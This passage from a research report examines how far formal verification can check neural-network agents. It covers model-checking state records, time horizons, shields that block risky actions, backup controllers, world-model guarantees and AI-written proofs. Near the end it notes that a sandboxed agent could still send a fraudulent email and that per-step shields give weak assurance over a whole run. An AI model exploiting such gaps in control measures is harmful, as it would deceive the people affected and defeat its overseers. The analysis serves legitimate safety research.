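| Transitions in the same two chains | 8.4 million | 52.4 million | 6.3 | +30% |
| State and memory pairs, at most | 1.44 million (2020) | 2.6 million (2026) | 1.8 | +10% |
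| Regions, built step by step | 225,000 (2020) | 24,184 (2022) | 0.11 | −67% |
| Latent states | 65,536 (2021) | 16,384 (2023) | 0.25 | −50% |
| Weights and biases, region checks | 8,770 (2020) | about 4,500 (2022) | 0.5 | −28% |
| Weights and biases, trained networks queried state by state | about 794,000 (2022) | about 825,000 (2026) | 1.04 | +1% |

Among these measures, only the number of transitions grew quickly, and it did so because the tasks differ. The robot's chain has eight transitions per state, while the collision-avoidance chain has about 30 because two obstacles move at random at the same time as the agent.

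Delgrange and colleagues shrank their latent model on purpose, and Bacci and Parker moved on to the harder case of randomized neural policies, so the declines do not mean that the methods got worse.

The horizon of the region-based checks rose from 7 steps in 2020 to 40 in 2021. A 2025 check had a horizon of 200 steps, but its car needs only about four to reach the goal, so 40 steps remains the longest horizon found that the system actually uses. Counting the 200 steps would misleadingly suggest that horizons nearly double every year.

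A trend line through such data would be weak even within a single row. Each row has two points, and a line through two points always fits perfectly, leaving no data to test the trend. The estimated growth also depends heavily on whether the grid is one cell larger or smaller along each side. If Gross and colleagues had stopped at a 10×10 grid, their chain would have had 1,000,000 states, and the record since 2015 would have fallen slightly. If their laptop had had enough memory for the 12×12 grid, the growth would have been 16% a year, a doubling about every five years, instead of 8%.

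The chains that COOL-MC has built also come from a small group of frequent collaborators, so the data partly reflect what that group wanted to study. A maximum over many independent attempts would be better evidence of what is possible.

### What solvers hold without a neural policy

The chain that COOL-MC builds contains no record that a network chose the actions. The capacity of ordinary solvers is therefore a fair measure of how large a chain from a neural policy could be, leaving aside the work of constructing it.

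The number of states alone is a poor guide to solving time. In 2015, Pathak and colleagues used the same 32 GB computer as in their robot experiments to repair models of Crowds, a protocol that hides the sender of a message by passing it between randomly chosen members of a group. The largest of these chains has 6,534,529 states and 14.8 million transitions, 3.7 times as many states as the largest neural chain checked seven years later. A check took about 15 seconds on average. The robot's chain has a sixth as many states, but a check took about two minutes when the program changed 100 states at a time.

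Model checking has handled much larger models for years. Gross's turn-based study checked a full MDP of about 100 million states. The 2015 paper *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage* went up to 3.5 billion states, about 2,000 times the neural record, by keeping most of the model on disk. Its program divides the states into blocks, then loads and updates one block at a time. Disks are slow at jumping between distant locations, so the program reads and writes each file from beginning to end.

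Symbolic storage can save even more memory on regular models. A model checker such as PRISM can store the states as a decision diagram instead of listing them one by one. The diagram is a graph that tests one variable after another and stores repeated parts only once. For example, 40 yes-or-no variables have 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, states in which an even number of the variables are "yes". A decision diagram can represent all of these states with 79 decision nodes, because it only has to track whether the number of "yes" values so far is even or odd.

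This saving is less likely to hold once a neural policy is added. The diagram stays small because the same pattern repeats, but a network's choices may change irregularly from state to state. A diagram for an arbitrary yes-or-no function of 40 variables generally needs billions of nodes. A trained network is not arbitrary, and some policies may be regular enough to compress well, but COOL-MC does not exploit this regularity because it lists the states.

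Graphics processors can speed up the repeated sums in value iteration, but they would have made little difference to the 2022 record, because even an instant solver would have saved only 7% of the time. Competitions between model checkers do not show the largest model each tool can hold, because they compare tools on shared benchmark models.

A published model can also be small because a small one serves its purpose. Volk and colleagues use a children's board game, First Orchard, to teach readers how to use Storm. The full game has about 22,500 states, which is close to the number in the 2026 bridge chain but is not Storm's limit. Their Python modelling library sets a low default limit on the number of states so that beginners notice when a toy model grows too large.

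### Why neural chains stopped growing

Memory limited COOL-MC in 2022, when the 12×12 chain was too large to check on an 8 GB laptop. Bacci and Parker had already used a computer with 64 GB in 2020. If memory use grows in proportion to the number of transitions, 64 GB could hold about 420 million transitions. That is enough for a 15×15 grid, which has 11.4 million states and roughly 345 million transitions. At the speed of the 12×12 run, COOL-MC would build this chain in about seven hours.

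Memory cannot explain the small chains of recent years, however. In 2026, Gross analysed the full platelet and bridge MDPs on a 16 GB machine. The platelet MDP has nearly as many states as the 2022 record, and the bridge MDP has nearly as many transitions. The policies' chains used only a small part of the machine's capacity.

The timings of Gross and colleagues also show that building the chain is the slow stage, but this does not rule out building a larger chain with more time. At 451 states per second, a week would yield about 270 million states, and Katz and colleagues ran their aircraft check for ten days.

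For networks that choose actions at random, Gross and Spieker processed only about 12 states per second on their 5×5 version of the collision-avoidance task. At that speed, an 11×11 grid would have taken about 42 hours instead of 70 minutes. This may be why they chose the smaller grid, although they do not say so.

Frozen Lake, taxi, collision avoidance and the small versions of Atari games each appear in several studies. There is less evidence that this reuse kept the chains small. Collision avoidance has an adjustable grid width, so anyone could reuse the same PRISM model with a wider grid and still set a new size record. Reuse probably matters more for comparing methods, where a familiar small task is convenient, than as a limit on size.

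Different research aims explain more of the plateau. In 2022, Gross and colleagues chose concise examples to demonstrate their tool's features. They planned to add safer training methods and support for partial observability, and did not mention larger models. Later studies tested further features, each of which can be tested on a chain of a few thousand states. This evidence is indirect, because a list of plans doesn't prove that a larger check would have succeeded. But together with the unused memory and short running times, it makes a lack of attempts the most plausible explanation for the plateau in concrete states.

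Researchers did aim for scale with the region-based methods. In 2020, Bacci and Parker named longer horizons and more complex environments as goals, and suggested more efficient region shapes as a way to reach them. Two years later, with the new shapes, the horizon reached 20 steps for the bouncing ball but no more than 7 for the other two tasks. The later networks chose actions probabilistically, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the shapes. Still, the limited progress suggests a technical obstacle, probably that regions multiply at each step and errors build up with them.

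The effort of writing a formal model may limit both approaches. The published checks of walking robots and the original *Breakout*, for example, only sampled runs from a simulator. This is consistent with that explanation, but no study found for this report has measured how much modelling effort limits the size of a check.

A fairly simple experiment could separate some of these causes by running the 2022 collision-avoidance model on a server with several hundred gigabytes of memory, first with one network query per state and then with queries in large batches. The first run would show how far memory alone moves the limit, and comparing the two would show how much time batching saves. No such experiment appears to have been published.

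## What the record implies for much larger agents

These state counts are easier to compare with those of larger agents in bits, since n bits can number 2ⁿ states. The largest neural chain that COOL-MC has checked has 1,771,561 states, which takes 21 bits. Doubling a solver's capacity adds one bit. The disk-based solver of 2015 handled 3.5 billion states, which takes 32 bits, but without a neural policy.

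The Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so specifying one takes about 16,610 bits, about 16 times as many as the Atari's memory holds.

The table shows how long the record would take to reach these sizes at different rates of growth.

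| Growth of the largest chain | Bits gained per year | Years to 1,024 bits | Years to 16,610 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year, as from 2015 to 2022 | 0.11 | 9,000 | 150,000 |
| Twofold a year | 1 | 1,000 | 16,600 |
| Tenfold a year | 3.3 | 300 | 5,000 |
| The number of bits doubles every year | 21 at first, then more | 5.6 | 9.6 |

The first three rows are impossible in practice. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even a computer that stored one state per atom would run out of atoms at 266 bits. Only the last row closes the gap within a lifetime, and it requires the number of states to square every year. That would take a method whose time and memory use grow with the number of variables instead of the number of states, which faster hardware can't provide. Decision diagrams sometimes scale this way for models with a regular structure, but nobody appears to have achieved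 it for a large neural policy.

### Possible and reachable states

The figures of 1,024 and 16,610 bits overstate what a checker would have to store, because they count everything the memory or the text could contain. In the platelet study, for example, representing every combination of the variables' values would take 34 bits, but the MDP needs only 21, and the states that the trained network reaches need 13.

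The gap could be far wider for an Atari game. If the game had no randomness and the policy always took the same action in the same state, only one run would be possible. A game of *Breakout* lasts about 26,500 steps on average, so numbering the states in a typical run would take about 15 bits, while the console's memory has 1,024. Randomness adds states. If each action can take effect in two ways, the number of possible histories doubles at every step, and after 1,024 steps it equals the number of possible memory settings. The number of reachable states depends on how often different histories lead to the same state, and no published study appears to have measured that number for an original Atari game.

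Text is a harder case because a transcript contains its own history, so two different transcripts never lead to the same state. A model that always picks the most probable token produces one text per prompt, so 1,000 tokens add at most 1,000 states. If the model samples tokens at random and has two plausible choices each time, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plausible texts. Unless the software excludes improbable tokens, all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length are reachable.

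*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* avoided this problem by fixing the random seeds and showing the model only the current state, so its largest chain needs only 10 bits. To check a language model that chooses at random, the method would need the token probabilities, which the study's software does not provide. An agent that keeps its transcript adds up to 17 bits with every token, and at 8% growth a year, the record would take 150 years to grow by 17 bits.

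### What an agent's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how fast agents are improving is also called a horizon, but it means something different. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Both groups work at METR, which evaluates AI models.

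The 27 hours are human working time, not a count of the agent's actions or the time the agent itself takes. One agent might finish such a task with 300 long commands and another with 30,000 short ones. Both would have the same time horizon, but a model checker would have to follow the second agent for 100 times as many steps. The time horizon is also based on task success, so it does not limit the probability that the agent does something harmful along the way.

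The hours are uncertain. In an update of its task collection, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The result also depends on the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on tasks that require judgement. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

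Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. If the largest checked chain grew as fast as the time horizon, it would still take 300 years to reach 1,024 bits. Longer tasks make an exact check harder because an agent that works for longer usually builds up a longer transcript and changes more files and systems. Length alone does not make the check harder, since an explicit chain can have an unbounded horizon.

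### Checking a shield instead of the agent

All these projections assume that someone wants to check the agent itself. Many researchers would rather check something smaller that limits what the agent can do. One such device is a shield, a program that blocks actions whose risk is too high. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how their tool Tempest, an extension of Storm, computes one. For each state s and action a, it calculates

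risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, t) · m(t), summed over all next states t,

where m(t) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state t. The shield allows the action if the risk is at or below a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky ones.

In the example of the robot on the icy path, the threshold is 0.18. At B, the shield allows walking, which has a risk of 0.5 · 1/3 = 0.167, and blocks jumping, which has a risk of 0.2. At A, the only action has a risk of 1/3, which exceeds the threshold, but the shield allows it because the robot has no alternative.

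Tempest never queries the agent's network, so computing the shield takes the same amount of work for a network of 9,000 weights as for a language model of any size. The shield's model also needs only the features that matter for safety. Suppose a warehouse robot has 20 variables with ten values each, or 10²⁰ states (67 bits), but collisions depend on only six of them. The shield's model would have a million states, fewer than the chains COOL-MC has already checked.

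In one of Pranger and Könighofer's experiments, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the number of falls during training small. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it fell in throughout training. In another experiment, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. Tempest modelled the opponent as an adversary that always makes the move that is worst for the agent, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably.

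A shield with a threshold above zero limits the risk of each decision assuming the safest possible actions follow, so it gives little assurance about a whole run. Suppose an agent can choose between a perfectly safe action and one that fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the agent in the same state. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows the risky action every time, and an agent that takes it 100 times fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

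Shields also require a larger model than COOL-MC's chains, because a shield has to assess every action, not only those the policy chooses. Tempest therefore needs the full MDP of the simplified model, which in the Pokémon endgame was thousands of times larger than the policies' chain. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that listing states explicitly restricts shields to small state spaces, and they plan to use symbolic storage instead.

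They call the construction of a faithful model a "formidable challenge". They solved it for their own grid worlds by generating the PRISM model automatically from the environment's definition. In other settings, someone has to decide which features to model, and omitting one can make the shield unsafe. The modeller can guard against this by letting an adversary control whatever is uncertain, but the shield may then block useful actions. For example, if a robot's model allows every worker to step in front of it at any moment, the shield may never let the robot enter an aisle.

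Someone also has to write the function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. This takes a few lines of code for a robot that knows its coordinates. But when an agent reads email and runs commands on a server, deciding whether a command is dangerous may be as hard as the agent's own task.

### A simple backup controller

A shield can also hand control to a fixed backup, such as a brake. The complex agent acts freely as long as the backup could still prevent an accident, and the proof covers only the backup and the switching rule.

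The cruise-control task shows how little such a proof can require. With braking and acceleration limited to 1 metre per second each second, a car that is closing in at v metres per second needs v²/2 metres to match the speed of the one in front. In the worst case, the agent accelerates for one more second before the backup takes over. It then covers v + 0.5 metres of the gap and is closing in at v + 1. The agent may therefore choose its own action whenever the gap is at least

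v + 0.5 + (v + 1)²/2.

At 4 metres per second, this distance is 4.5 + 12.5 = 17 metres, and the backup brakes whenever the gap is smaller. If the car starts with enough room to brake, it never hits the one in front, however long the drive lasts and whatever network controls it. The region-based check of the same task covered seven steps and took up to three hours.

This guarantee assumes that the car in front never brakes. If it does, 17 metres may be too little. A rule that allows for emergency braking needs a larger gap and interferes more often. Some tasks have no safe fallback. A lander cannot stop in mid-air, and withholding treatment from a patient with sepsis is itself dangerous. An operator can usually halt a software agent, but halting it doesn't undo a payment or recall an email, so the switching rule has to detect a harmful action before it happens.

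### Guarantees that rest on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a general framework for such guarantees with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the world model. COOL-MC has the same three parts on a small scale, with a PRISM file as the world model, a PCTL formula as the specification and Storm as the verifier.

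Delgrange finds training a policy first and checking it afterwards unsatisfactory, because the environment and the goals may change. In his 2026 proposal, a language model writes the world model while the agent operates. For example, if a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked, the language model revises the requirement and writes a new PRISM program for the changed warehouse. Storm checks the program and reports any errors, and the language model corrects them. The robot then acts on the result and collects new observations for the next revision. Successful checks could also serve as rewards for training the language model to write better programs.

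If this worked, it would remove much of the effort of writing models by hand. But Storm can only check whether the program meets the requirement, so a program that leaves out the forklifts may pass even though the real warehouse has them. Delgrange himself warns that the programs may contradict one another, that repeated checks may take too long, and that errors can grow as the model or the requirement drifts from its original meaning. He adds that earlier ways of building verification into training either need an accurate model or fully known dynamics, or don't scale, and that these assumptions fail in open-ended settings.

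Longer tasks make errors in a world model more harmful. Under the bound for latent models, the error allowed per step shrinks in proportion to the average length of a run. Keeping the gap in a probability below 0.1 requires an error of about 0.001 per step for runs that average 100 steps, and about 0.00001 for runs that average 10,000 steps.

Proponents can reply that a model doesn't have to be accurate if it is pessimistic enough. An interval MDP, for example, remains valid as long as the true probabilities lie within its intervals. A formal model also makes its assumptions explicit so others can test them, as Peper and colleagues did by measuring whether new images resembled the ones their guarantee was based on. Sceptics can answer that an interval covers only uncertainty about events that somebody thought to include. The list of such events may be nearly complete for a robot in a fenced-off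 hall, but nobody knows how to write one for an agent that negotiates with people over the internet.

Writing the specification is a separate difficulty, because "the agent misleads a customer" is harder to define than "the robot hits a worker." An experiment on finding software bugs indicates how much a precise rule helps. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs by writing informal correctness proofs. The model found all 21 when it was given the rule that the code had to obey, but only eight when it had to work out the rule from the code.

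The same tests also support a more hopeful view. When the models reviewed the code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the newer models recognised many of the older bugs. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. Models are evidently getting better at inferring what a program should do. Inferring what behaviour people would accept from an agent is a broader task, and there is no patched version to compare against.

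### What AI-written proofs change

Formal proofs about software used to take enormous human effort. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this, because they can write proofs and a small, reliable program can check them. If a step is wrong, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

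Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which would have taken 18,000 person-years at seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year. AI-written proofs may be wordier than human ones, so this figure may overstate the labour saved, but the saving is still very large.

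These proofs also cover far more cases than any model checker could list. They show that programs built from the libraries do not crash on inputs below a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that limit as 64 MB. An input of that size has about 512 million bits, 30,000 times as many as the 1,000-token text.

A proof can cover so many inputs because it doesn't go through them one by one. Suppose a program reads a file of n bytes and stops when its counter reaches n. The counter starts at 0, and adding 1 to a whole number below n never takes it past n, so the program never reads beyond the end of the file. This argument holds for files of any length. The rule for the backup brake and the supermartingale certificates described earlier work the same way. A large number of bits therefore doesn't prevent a proof if the system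 has a regularity that the proof can use.

AI has greatly reduced the human work of finding and writing an argument, but an exact check with COOL-MC needs almost none of that work once the model exists, because Storm solves the equations automatically. The check is hard because it has to cover every state, and a language model that wrote out the same calculation as a proof would not reduce the number of states. With one line per state, 180 million lines would cover 28 bits, only seven more than the 2022 record.

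AI can reduce the work of enumeration only by finding an argument that avoids it, and some systems almost certainly have no short safety proof for a human or an AI to find. For a system of n yes-or-no variables with short rules for their next values, deciding whether it can ever reach a bad state is among the hardest problems in the complexity class PSPACE. If every such system that never reaches a bad state had a reasonably short proof of this, PSPACE would equal another class, NP, and most computer scientists believe the two are different.

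This leaves open whether trained agents are among them. Programmers usually have a reason why their code works, and a proof can make that reason precise. Training does not supply such a reason, and the network's behaviour may change irregularly from one input to the next. But the quadrotor controller of Tian and colleagues needed only 39 numbers, so some policies are much simpler than their networks. An AI that found such regularities in larger policies, or good certificates and abstractions for them, could extend the limit far more than faster solvers could. The proofs for the 123 libraries don't test this, because they concern ordinary compiled code.

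Cryptographic proofs already work on very large networks, but they address a different question from model checking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Its developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Such a proof could confirm that the actions in a Markov chain came from the stated model, but it would not show what the model would do on other inputs.

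Proponents have a better case where the environment is software. A sandbox, a program that restricts which files and network connections an agent can use, has exact rules. A proof that no sequence of commands can write outside a certain folder would hold for agents of any size and transcripts of any length. It would need no probabilities, because it would treat the agent as an adversary that could issue any commands. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, quotes Clark Barrett, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and co-founder of a software verification company, who argues that the methods that have settled famous mathematical conjectures can also verify software.

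Metz also explains that this approach is limited because someone must first specify how the software should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that happens once people use it. The proofs for the 123 libraries were unusually easy to specify, because a crash is a fault in almost any program. Agents have no equally general fault. A sandbox that lets an agent send email can provably protect every file outside the agent's folder and still let it send a fraudulent message, because fraud depends on what the recipient believes, which the sandbox's model doesn't include.
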